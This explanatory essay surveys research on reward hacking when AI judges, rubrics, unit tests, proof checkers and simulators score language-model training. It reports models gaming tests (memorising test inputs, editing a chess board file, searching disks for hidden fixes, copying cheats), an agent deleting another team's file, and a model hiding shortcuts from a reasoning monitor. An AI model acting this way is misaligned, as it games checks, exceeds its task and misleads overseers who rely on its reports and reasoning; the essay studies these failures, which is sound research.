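*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) separates a judge's biases from its errors. A judge that accepts 7 as the square root of 36 makes an error because it misjudges the content. A judge is biased if its verdict changes when a reply gains an irrelevant feature, such as a more confident tone or an impressive citation. Zhou and colleagues list 12 biases, including preferences for long replies, flattery of the user and whatever most people supposedly believe. They tested 18 judges, counting only cases that a judge got right before they added the irrelevant feature, and found significant biases that varied from judge to judge.

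A policy in training usually gains more from an AI judge's bias than from its factual errors, because a preference for confident language can raise scores on thousands of questions, while a mistake about one square root helps on only one.

Some biases are specific to one judge. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared five models and found that most preferred longer replies even when the extra length was filler, while Claude Sonnet 4 preferred concise ones. All five usually chose the longer reply when it was more complete, with accuracies of 88% to 100%. A policy that learned to pad its replies for one judge could get lower scores from another.

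In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted such biases to study how policies find them. They added 0.5 to an ordinary judge's score whenever a second judge detected a chosen feature: particular words, a set format, phrases of blessing, or self-praise. They trained a small model with each feature on two datasets, and in six of the eight cases the model learned to produce the feature while the ordinary judge's score stalled or fell. Training with the self-praise bonus on medical questions lowered the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 36.1, whereas the same training without the bonus raised it to 47.4.

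Exploitation began between steps 68 and 478. It began sooner when the feature tended to occur in good answers, probably because training for good answers also made the feature more common. The researchers chose the biases and the size of the bonus, so the experiment shows how exploitation develops but not how often natural biases lead to it.

Natural flaws can also attract a policy. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found*, used unmodified AI judges as the only source of reward for a small model that solved maths problems. The judges sometimes accepted answers with no mathematical content. Such answers were too rare in the model's normal output to matter, so the researchers first trained it to produce 14 kinds of them occasionally. They then predicted which kind the model would exploit first from its exposure:

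exposure = replies per training step × share of replies of that kind × chance that the judge accepts one

With 256 replies per step, a trick that appears in 2% of replies and fools the judge 60% of the time earns about three rewards per step. One that appears in only 0.5% of replies but fools the judge 90% of the time earns about one. Policies exploited their judge in 12 of 36 runs. The first trick to spread had the highest exposure in all 12 of those runs, but the highest acceptance rate in only six.

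The policies exploited judges only on hard problems, where honest attempts seldom succeed, so an accepted trick gets a large advantage. No policy exploited its judge in the three runs without planted tricks, which suggests that a flaw in the judge is harmless until the policy happens to produce something that triggers it. The policies could learn to exploit their judges by trial and error, without any information about them, so the experiment is evidence only that policies come to fit their judges, not that they model them.

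### Better judges and better rubrics

A more capable judge should make fewer mistakes for a policy to exploit. Mahmoud and colleagues tested this by training copies of one model on medical and science questions with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three leading models from different companies served as a reference panel. Every 25 steps, the researchers measured the share of criteria newly credited by the training judge that all three panel members rejected.

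| Training judge | Medical: new credits rejected by the panel | Science: new credits rejected by the panel |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The change in the gap between the judges' scores during training is more informative than the gap's size. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) points out about a similar comparison that a judge that is only too lenient would differ from a stricter one by a constant amount, while a widening gap suggests that the policy is fitting its outputs to the judge.

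On HealthBench, a separate check, the model trained on medical questions with the weak judge improved until step 200, then lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, although the scores from the weak judge kept rising. The model trained with the stronger judge was still improving at its last checkpoint.

The rubrics had another problem, which the stronger judge did not solve. After the model's medical training with that judge, the panel preferred its replies to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts when applying the rubrics. Without the rubrics, the panel preferred the original model's replies on 78.4%. On seven-point scales, completeness had risen by 1.07, but factual correctness had fallen by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

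Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the weighting of their rubrics explains this result. About 90% of the weight went to things a reply should contain, and under 9% to checking whether claims were true or whether something unwanted was absent. It is easier to list the facts a good answer should contain than every way an answer could go wrong. The trained model wrote longer replies with more claims, including more false ones. This evidence is correlational because the researchers did not retrain the model with different rubric weights. The reference panel also consisted of AI models, which may miss the same errors as the training judges.

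### Rubrics that reward agreement

A rubric can also bring back the preference for agreement that AI feedback was supposed to avoid. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used paired rubrics to track a growing bias, and those rubrics show how this can happen.

The researchers started with 3,602 values drawn from real conversations between people and AI assistants. A language model rated how likely each value was to make a judge favour sycophancy. For each of the 200 highest-rated values, it then predicted which replies a judge devoted to that value would choose in 20 scenarios. From the top 50, the researchers picked 20 that covered different themes, such as empathy, courtesy, mentorship and customer focus.

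Claude Opus wrote a rubric for each value from instructions that did not mention sycophancy, but several rubrics rewarded it. The supportiveness rubric favoured replies that "validate their views", and the social harmony rubric favoured replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". A paired rubric for each value stressed its opposite, usually accuracy or a willingness to disagree.

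For each of the 40 rubrics, the researchers trained a copy of Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, with GRPO for 1,000 steps. They trained one more copy with a neutral rubric. The judge, GPT-OSS-120B, scored each reply from 1 to 5. The researchers then gave each copy about 3,300 test messages and measured how often it agreed inappropriately.

| Rubric used in training | Inappropriate agreement |
|---|---|
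| Value emphasised (average of 20) | 39.88% |
| Neutral | 37.89% |
| Value suppressed (average of 20) | 36.93% |

The copy trained to emphasise a value agreed inappropriately more often than its counterpart in all 20 pairs, which makes chance an unlikely explanation. The effect was small, however. The largest gap, for supportiveness, was 5.98 percentage points, and about a third of the average gap came from the opposite rubrics pushing agreement below the neutral level. The average rise above neutral was only two points, even though some of the emphasised rubrics, such as the one for social harmony, came close to instructing the judge to reward agreement. The gap was still growing when training stopped, so longer training might have widened it.

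With the 20 randomly chosen values, the direction of the effect depended on the rubric. For example, emphasising self-expression increased inappropriate agreement, while emphasising clinical precision reduced it. The main experiment therefore shows that a rubric can create pressure to agree, but not how often developers' rubrics do so. Bhattacharjee and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and they tested only one small model and one training method.

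No human rater produced these scores, and the judge could reward agreement by correctly applying the rubric as written. People value support and harmony, and descriptions of those values can introduce a preference for agreement into training even when the scorer does not enjoy being agreed with.

### What depends on the evaluator being human

Some of the pressure to model the evaluator comes from human limits and needs. A policy can gain reward when a contractor runs out of time, a user enjoys praise, or a lonely user rewards encouragement. Replacing these people with an AI judge removes those gains. It also makes knowledge of people less useful for earning reward, to the extent that the judge's verdicts differ from human raters' verdicts.

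The 1,000-question example does not depend on the rater being human. An AI judge may make fewer errors than a person, but those errors may be easier to predict because fewer are random slips and the judge repeats its mistakes consistently.

Suppose an AI judge makes 80 errors where the human rater made 100, but its errors are more regular, so the policy predicts 72 of them instead of 60, with the same 10 false alarms. The policy's reward for exploiting the evaluator, measured as its lead over a truthful policy, grows from 50 points to 62 even though the AI judge is more accurate.

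Lyu and colleagues found something similar with two related judges. On hard problems, policies exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs, but the less accurate one in only one of three. The more accurate judge was much more likely to accept the tricks the policy already produced.

A policy built from the same language model as its judge may also share many of the judge's preferences from the start. It could then predict the judge's assessment of a reply fairly well from its own, without needing a separate model of any evaluator, human or AI.

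Scoring with several judges from different companies would reduce the reward for suiting one judge's taste in length or wording. It would help less with mistakes that the judges share, such as giving full credit when a reply meets only half of a criterion. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, the weak judge gave about seven times as many wrong credits as the strong one, but both made the same kinds of mistakes in nearly the same proportions.

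## Replacing human raters with tests, proof checkers and simulators

A program can also produce the training score by checking a maths answer against a known solution or by running a piece of software. Developers use these verifiable rewards in the same training algorithms as scores from an AI judge.

*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) describes how developers build coding tasks. They find a bug that programmers once fixed in a public project and restore the version from before the fix. The policy receives this old version and a description of the bug. When it finishes, a program runs hidden tests that fail on the old version and pass on the programmers' fixed version. Nobody has to judge the code, so developers can set a great many such tasks.

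Premise 1 of the argument still holds, because work can pass a check without doing what the user wanted. But the evaluator's mistakes have a different cause. A rater may accept a false claim about salted water because they believe it, whereas a program accepts bad work because its programmers left something out. Whether knowledge of people helps a policy exploit that omission depends on the program.

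### What a policy gains by modelling a program

Some automated evaluators reveal almost nothing about people, while others are a programmer's attempt to write down what a user wants.

| Evaluator | What a policy gains by modelling it | Is there a psychology to model? |
|---|---|---|
| Game rules or a proof checker | Nothing beyond the rules, which it needs for the task anyway | No |
| Physical simulator | Reward for exploiting errors in the simulated physics | No, though someone defines success |
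| Visible unit tests | Reward for code that works only on the tested inputs | Hardly any, since the policy can read the tests |
| Hidden tests of a user's intent | Reward for concentrating on the cases the author probably tested | Yes, the author's |

A Go program can learn by playing against itself, with the rules deciding who has won. It has to represent the rules to play at all, but the rules contain nothing about anyone's beliefs. If it played against humans, predicting their moves might help it win, but they would be its opponents, not its evaluators.

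Clear rules help only if the policy can't tamper with the system that applies them. Ward (2026), in *You cannot allow an AI to break the law*, recounts an experiment in which Palisade Research, an AI safety group, told models to beat Stockfish, a chess engine far too strong for them. OpenAI's o3 never won a normal game, but it hacked the environment in 88% of its runs, for instance by editing the file that stored the board. An earlier model, o1-preview, attempted hacks in 36% of its 123 runs. The hacks required knowledge of files, not people. Palisade was testing finished models, but during training, exploiting the same weakness would have earned reward.

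Simulators are less exact than game rules because they approximate the world. *Gemini 4 Argon for Robotics* (Rao, 2026) describes a Google model that controlled a four-legged robot with an arm. To practise stepping on a rubbish bin's pedal and throwing away soda cans, the model built a virtual copy of the bin in a physics simulator. If a simulator like this let cans pass through a closed lid, a policy in training might learn to push them through. The trick would fail on a real bin, and the developers would see their mistake. Errors in human judgement often go uncorrected because no such failure exposes them.

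### Proof checkers and the choice of theorem

Formal proof checking is the clearest example. Someone writes a theorem in a language such as Lean, in which every term has an exact definition, and the policy writes a proof in the same language. The checker accepts each step only if a fixed rule derives it from the axioms, the theorem's assumptions or earlier steps, so a confident tone or a compliment to the reader has no effect on the result.

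Unless its code has a bug, a proof checker almost never accepts an invalid proof. In the 1,000-question example, its error rate e would be practically zero, so a policy would only lose reward by trying to predict its errors.

But a person, or an AI system acting for one, still chooses and states the theorem. Suppose a developer wants a correct sorting program and asks for a proof that its output is always in ascending order. A program that returns an empty list for every input meets this condition, and the checker correctly accepts the proof. The developer forgot to require that the output contain the same items as the input.

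The policy can exploit this omission just by reading the statement. Knowing what the developer meant could help it notice the problem, but the reward gives it no reason to report what it notices. The danger is small for a famous conjecture, whose statement many mathematicians have examined, but greater when perhaps one person has read the statement, as with a new claim about a piece of software.

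### Incomplete tests

Most software has no proof of correctness, so developers rely on unit tests, which compare the code's output on chosen inputs with the expected output. Suppose a policy must write a function that recognises leap years, and the tests cover 2000, 2023 and 2024. The correct rule accepts years divisible by 4, except for century years that are not divisible by 400. A function that checks only for divisibility by 4 passes all three tests but is wrong about 1900. A function that accepts only the stored years 2000 and 2024 also passes, but it is wrong about every other leap year.

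The first function might be an honest mistake, but the second is clearly a trick. If the policy can see the tests, it can write either function without any information about the person who wrote the tests.

Hiding the tests prevents this kind of copying but rewards the policy for predicting what their author chose to test. Suppose a program should handle 20 unusual cases, the hidden tests cover five of them, and the policy has time to handle only ten. If it chooses ten at random, it has a 1.6% chance of including all five. If it can predict programmers' choices well enough to narrow the 20 cases to 12 that include all five, and it chooses ten of those at random, the chance is 32%. The program handles ten cases either way, but with the prediction it is about 20 times as likely to earn the reward.

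A policy that could handle all 20 cases would gain nothing from predicting which ones the test author checks. The prediction may also do no harm, because a careful author tests the cases that matter most to users. As with approval, the problem arises when the tested cases differ from the ones that matter most to users, because the reward depends only on the tested ones.

To measure how far passing tests can overstate the quality of a program, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks. An agent is a language model that works through a task by itself, reading files, running commands and editing code. The agents could see one set of tests, which checked each feature separately. A second, hidden set combined the features as a user would. For a database, the visible tests checked filtering, joining and grouping one at a time, and a hidden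 test might use all three in one query. The written instructions had already asked for all of this. The measure is

gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

Every leading agent passed nearly all the visible tests, but the gap between visible and hidden test scores grew with project size. The gap's 90th percentile, which only the worst tenth of runs exceeded, rose by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the length of the reference program. On projects of more than 25,000 lines, the worst gap was 100 points. One agent that had to build a compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions, instead produced a 2,900-line table of memorised test inputs.

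Zhao and colleagues call this difference the "reward hacking gap", but an agent that tried honestly and failed to make the parts work together would also have a gap. Stronger models had smaller gaps, which fits a lack of ability at least as well as gaming. The memorised compiler is much clearer evidence of gaming. Whether the gap came from gaming or a lack of ability, the visible tests gave little information about which programs worked.

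*Truthgate* (2026) describes ImpossibleBench, a benchmark that avoids the ambiguity by using tasks whose tests no honest solution can pass. Leading models often passed them anyway. Some changed the tests or wrote special cases for the tested inputs. Others redefined equality so that a wrong answer matched the expected one.

*EvilGenie* (2025) found that all three commercial coding agents it covered sometimes gamed tests, and that this was far more common on problems with ambiguous instructions. Among Anthropic's reasoning models, newer versions gamed tests less often. That may be real progress, or the models may now game tests mainly on tasks harder than those in the benchmark.

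### Searching for the answer

A policy that finds the hidden tests doesn't need to predict them. Gui gave models from several developers 20 hard tasks from three large software projects, including Linux, and ran each model three times per task. He had removed every trace of the later fixes and blocked internet access, so the models could not find the fixes.

Nearly every model looked anyway, typically after an honest attempt had stalled. They looked first for later versions in the project's history, then for deleted data in its underlying storage, and finally across the whole disk for a newer copy of the code or the hidden tests. They rarely searched on easier problems.

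Gui argues that the models learned this shortcut in training environments whose builders had mistakenly left the answers in the project history. That would make it a habit like Ana's, which continues after it has stopped being useful. The explanation is plausible, but Gui tested finished models and did not examine their training. Alternatively, a model that did not know the search would fail might reasonably have tried it in case it worked.

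*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) comes closer to testing whether agents act on information about their evaluator. Vaid ran teams of agents that were built on six leading models and shared a record of their submissions. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of the agents cheated in the first round, before the record held anything to copy.

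In some of the experiments, Vaid changed only the label on a teammate's cheat. Nearly every agent copied a cheat labelled "accepted", and most copied one labelled "rejected". The agents' behaviour depended partly on the evaluator's verdict, as Carla's essays depended on her examiner's tastes. But most agents copied even a rejected cheat, which looks more like imitation. The effect also carried over to new problems with an empty record, where 70% of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had not.

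### Current cheating rates

Reward hacking is difficult to measure. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, defines it as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent, and notes that both human inspectors and AI judges can be unreliable at spotting it. Efroni therefore plants exploits in the tasks that a program can detect when an agent uses them.

The broadest current comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup Gray Swan launched in December 2026. It covers 20 models, and each model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

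| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The low rates show that heavy use of automated rewards doesn't necessarily produce an agent that cheats often on ordinary tasks. They don't contradict Gui's results, because he tested different models on unusually hard tasks. Gray Swan's definition of cheating also covers more than gaming a score. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store and deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using. The agent overstepped its task, but it didn't need a model of an evaluator to do so.

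Even an evaluator that is never wrong about the answer can reward cheating. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) studied cybersecurity tests in which a model has to break into a simulated system and retrieve a secret string of characters. A program can check with certainty whether the string is correct, but not how the model obtained it. In results from July 2026, five models attempted to cheat, unprompted, in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs, for example by searching the internet for published solutions or attacking systems outside the task. AISI treats these figures as lower bounds because its monitor may have missed some attempts.

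### Feedback on results and feedback on process

A developer might score how an agent worked as well as what it produced, to stop it from looking up its answers. This can put information about people back into training. Scott Garrabrant, who co-wrote *Thoughts on Human Models*, and Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, discussed this problem in 2021. The transcript is published as *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI* (Bensinger, 2021).

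Shah proposed thinking of human modelling as a scale from 0 to 10. In his view, a system's place on the scale depends mainly on its task and much less on who supplies the feedback. A system may learn little about the people who train it to solve physics problems, while one that sells products has to learn a lot about its customers, even if a program counts the sales.

Garrabrant replied that the training methods they were discussing require people to do more than judge answers. In iterated distillation and amplification, for example, people break hard questions into easier ones with the help of AI systems, and a new system learns from the process. The people also oversee the reasoning, which Garrabrant thought would draw on much of what makes them human, even when the question was about physics.

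Shah then restated the point as a distinction between feedback on results and feedback on process. Feedback on results can be nearly independent of people, because a correct prediction about a particle is correct whoever checks it. Feedback on process needs a standard of good reasoning, and nobody knows how to specify a correct one without relying on human judgement. People therefore supply their own standard, and the system learns about them from it. For example, a proof checker's verdict on a finished proof contains no information about mathematicians' tastes. If a mathematician also scores how the policy searched for the proof, the policy can learn from the scores which approaches that person finds sensible.

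Garrabrant tentatively accepted this version, which he thought went further than what he had said. Shah acknowledged that he had not appreciated the point before and had started with a stronger claim. He still thought the task mattered most. To illustrate, with made-up numbers, he suggested that process feedback might multiply the human information in a physics system by ten but add only 1% in a sales system.

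They disagreed more about what to do. Garrabrant wanted to avoid human models mainly because they make a system harder to oversee. He thought overseers might learn to distinguish a system's thoughts about physics from its thoughts about people, but he saw no hope of distinguishing an honest use of a human model from a manipulative one. If a system was not supposed to think about people at all, any sign that it was doing so would be a warning.

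Shah agreed that the second distinction was harder but was more optimistic about oversight. He also thought it was dangerous to score only results, because the system could reach them through reasoning its developers would reject. A far more capable system might also decide to learn about people later, for its own purposes, without having been trained in how to treat them. Shah judged the approach with human oversight more than a hundred times as likely to work. Garrabrant argued that the two approaches carry different kinds of risk and that researchers had neglected one of them. He did not claim that avoiding human models was safer.

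### A penalty on written reasoning

Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a small training run in which Google accidentally let a penalty for shortcuts cover what the model wrote while thinking. The run was not part of any production model.

*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes figures from Google's safety report. Open discussion of shortcuts, measured by how often terms related to hacking appeared, fell by 61%, while signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% at the end.

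If those signs reflect the number of shortcuts, there were 126 shortcuts by the end for every 100 at the start. Silent shortcuts rose from about 11 to 46, while those the model mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. The 61% fall in the wording therefore greatly exaggerates any improvement. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the training process could not see the reasoning, so the penalty is the likely cause.

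OpenAI had reported a similar effect in 2025. According to Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026), penalising a model's reasoning reduced its cheating but did not end it, while mentions of cheating disappeared. Developers could therefore lose a useful way to detect cheating. In the same research, a monitor that saw only a model's actions caught 60% of one kind of cheating, while one that also read the reasoning caught 95%.

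Neither result requires the model to have represented anyone's beliefs. Reasoning that avoided certain words earned more reward, so training made it more common. This is the simplest form of fit. The lesson for developers is to read the reasoning but keep it out of the reward, so that it can still be used as an independent audit. Google cites its own run as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

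### The limits of automated feedback

Many tasks people want done can't be checked automatically. A program can test whether a transport network connects every district, but not whether residents will like living with it. *Thoughts on Human Models* points out that explicit specifications usually leave out something people want. Doing without human judgement would require translating useful tasks into exact ones that don't refer to people. Even with a system that could prove any theorem, people would still have to work out how to use it to make the future better.

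Shah's objection about usefulness is similar. He expected systems without human models to struggle with many valuable tasks, and thought they would probably lose out to systems that could deal with people. He granted that systems without human models can do some important science, such as AlphaFold's prediction of protein shapes. He favoured steering AI towards physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing, but thought this had little to do with technical research on training methods.

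Kumar and Garrabrant suggested adapting some methods built around human feedback by replacing the person with an independent program. In a later conversation, Shah and Garrabrant agreed that this is possible but removes much of the methods' appeal. For example, in debate, a proposed training method, two AI systems argue and a person judges. Shah said that if the judge is replaced by a program that scores only who wins, debate becomes an ordinary two-player game, like those AlphaZero learned by playing against itself.

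Tasks leak information about the people who set them, whatever produces the score. Kumar and Garrabrant noted this about abstract puzzles, and they expect more to leak when someone designs a puzzle to represent a human problem. The coding tasks that Gui describes leak much more. A large collection of them reveals which mistakes programmers make, which they notice and which they consider worth fixing, and this would help a policy guess what a hidden test covers.

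Nobody has a settled way to measure such leaks. Garrabrant's rough guide was mutual information, which is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. By that measure alone, a system that understood gravity would seem to model physicists, since they understand it too. Donald Hobson, another participant in the conversation, suggested counting only the information about people that goes beyond what the physics and other background facts already provide.

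Present-day assistants learn more about people from the text they are trained on before any feedback than from the feedback itself. A Go program that starts from random play never sees such text. Automated feedback cannot remove that knowledge from assistants. At most, it avoids rewarding them for using it to predict an evaluator, and hidden tests may fail to do even that. Using a program as the evaluator does not prevent reward-seeking either, since most of the graders in the experiments that found it in o3 were programs.

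Most assistants also learn from several kinds of feedback at once. In the pasta water example, a program could check that the suggested amount of salt falls within a set range. Someone would still have to choose the range, and a rater or an AI judge would still have to score whether the reply corrects the myth clearly and kindly. The same network learns from both scores, so it can still gain by modelling the judge even if modelling the program brings no benefit.
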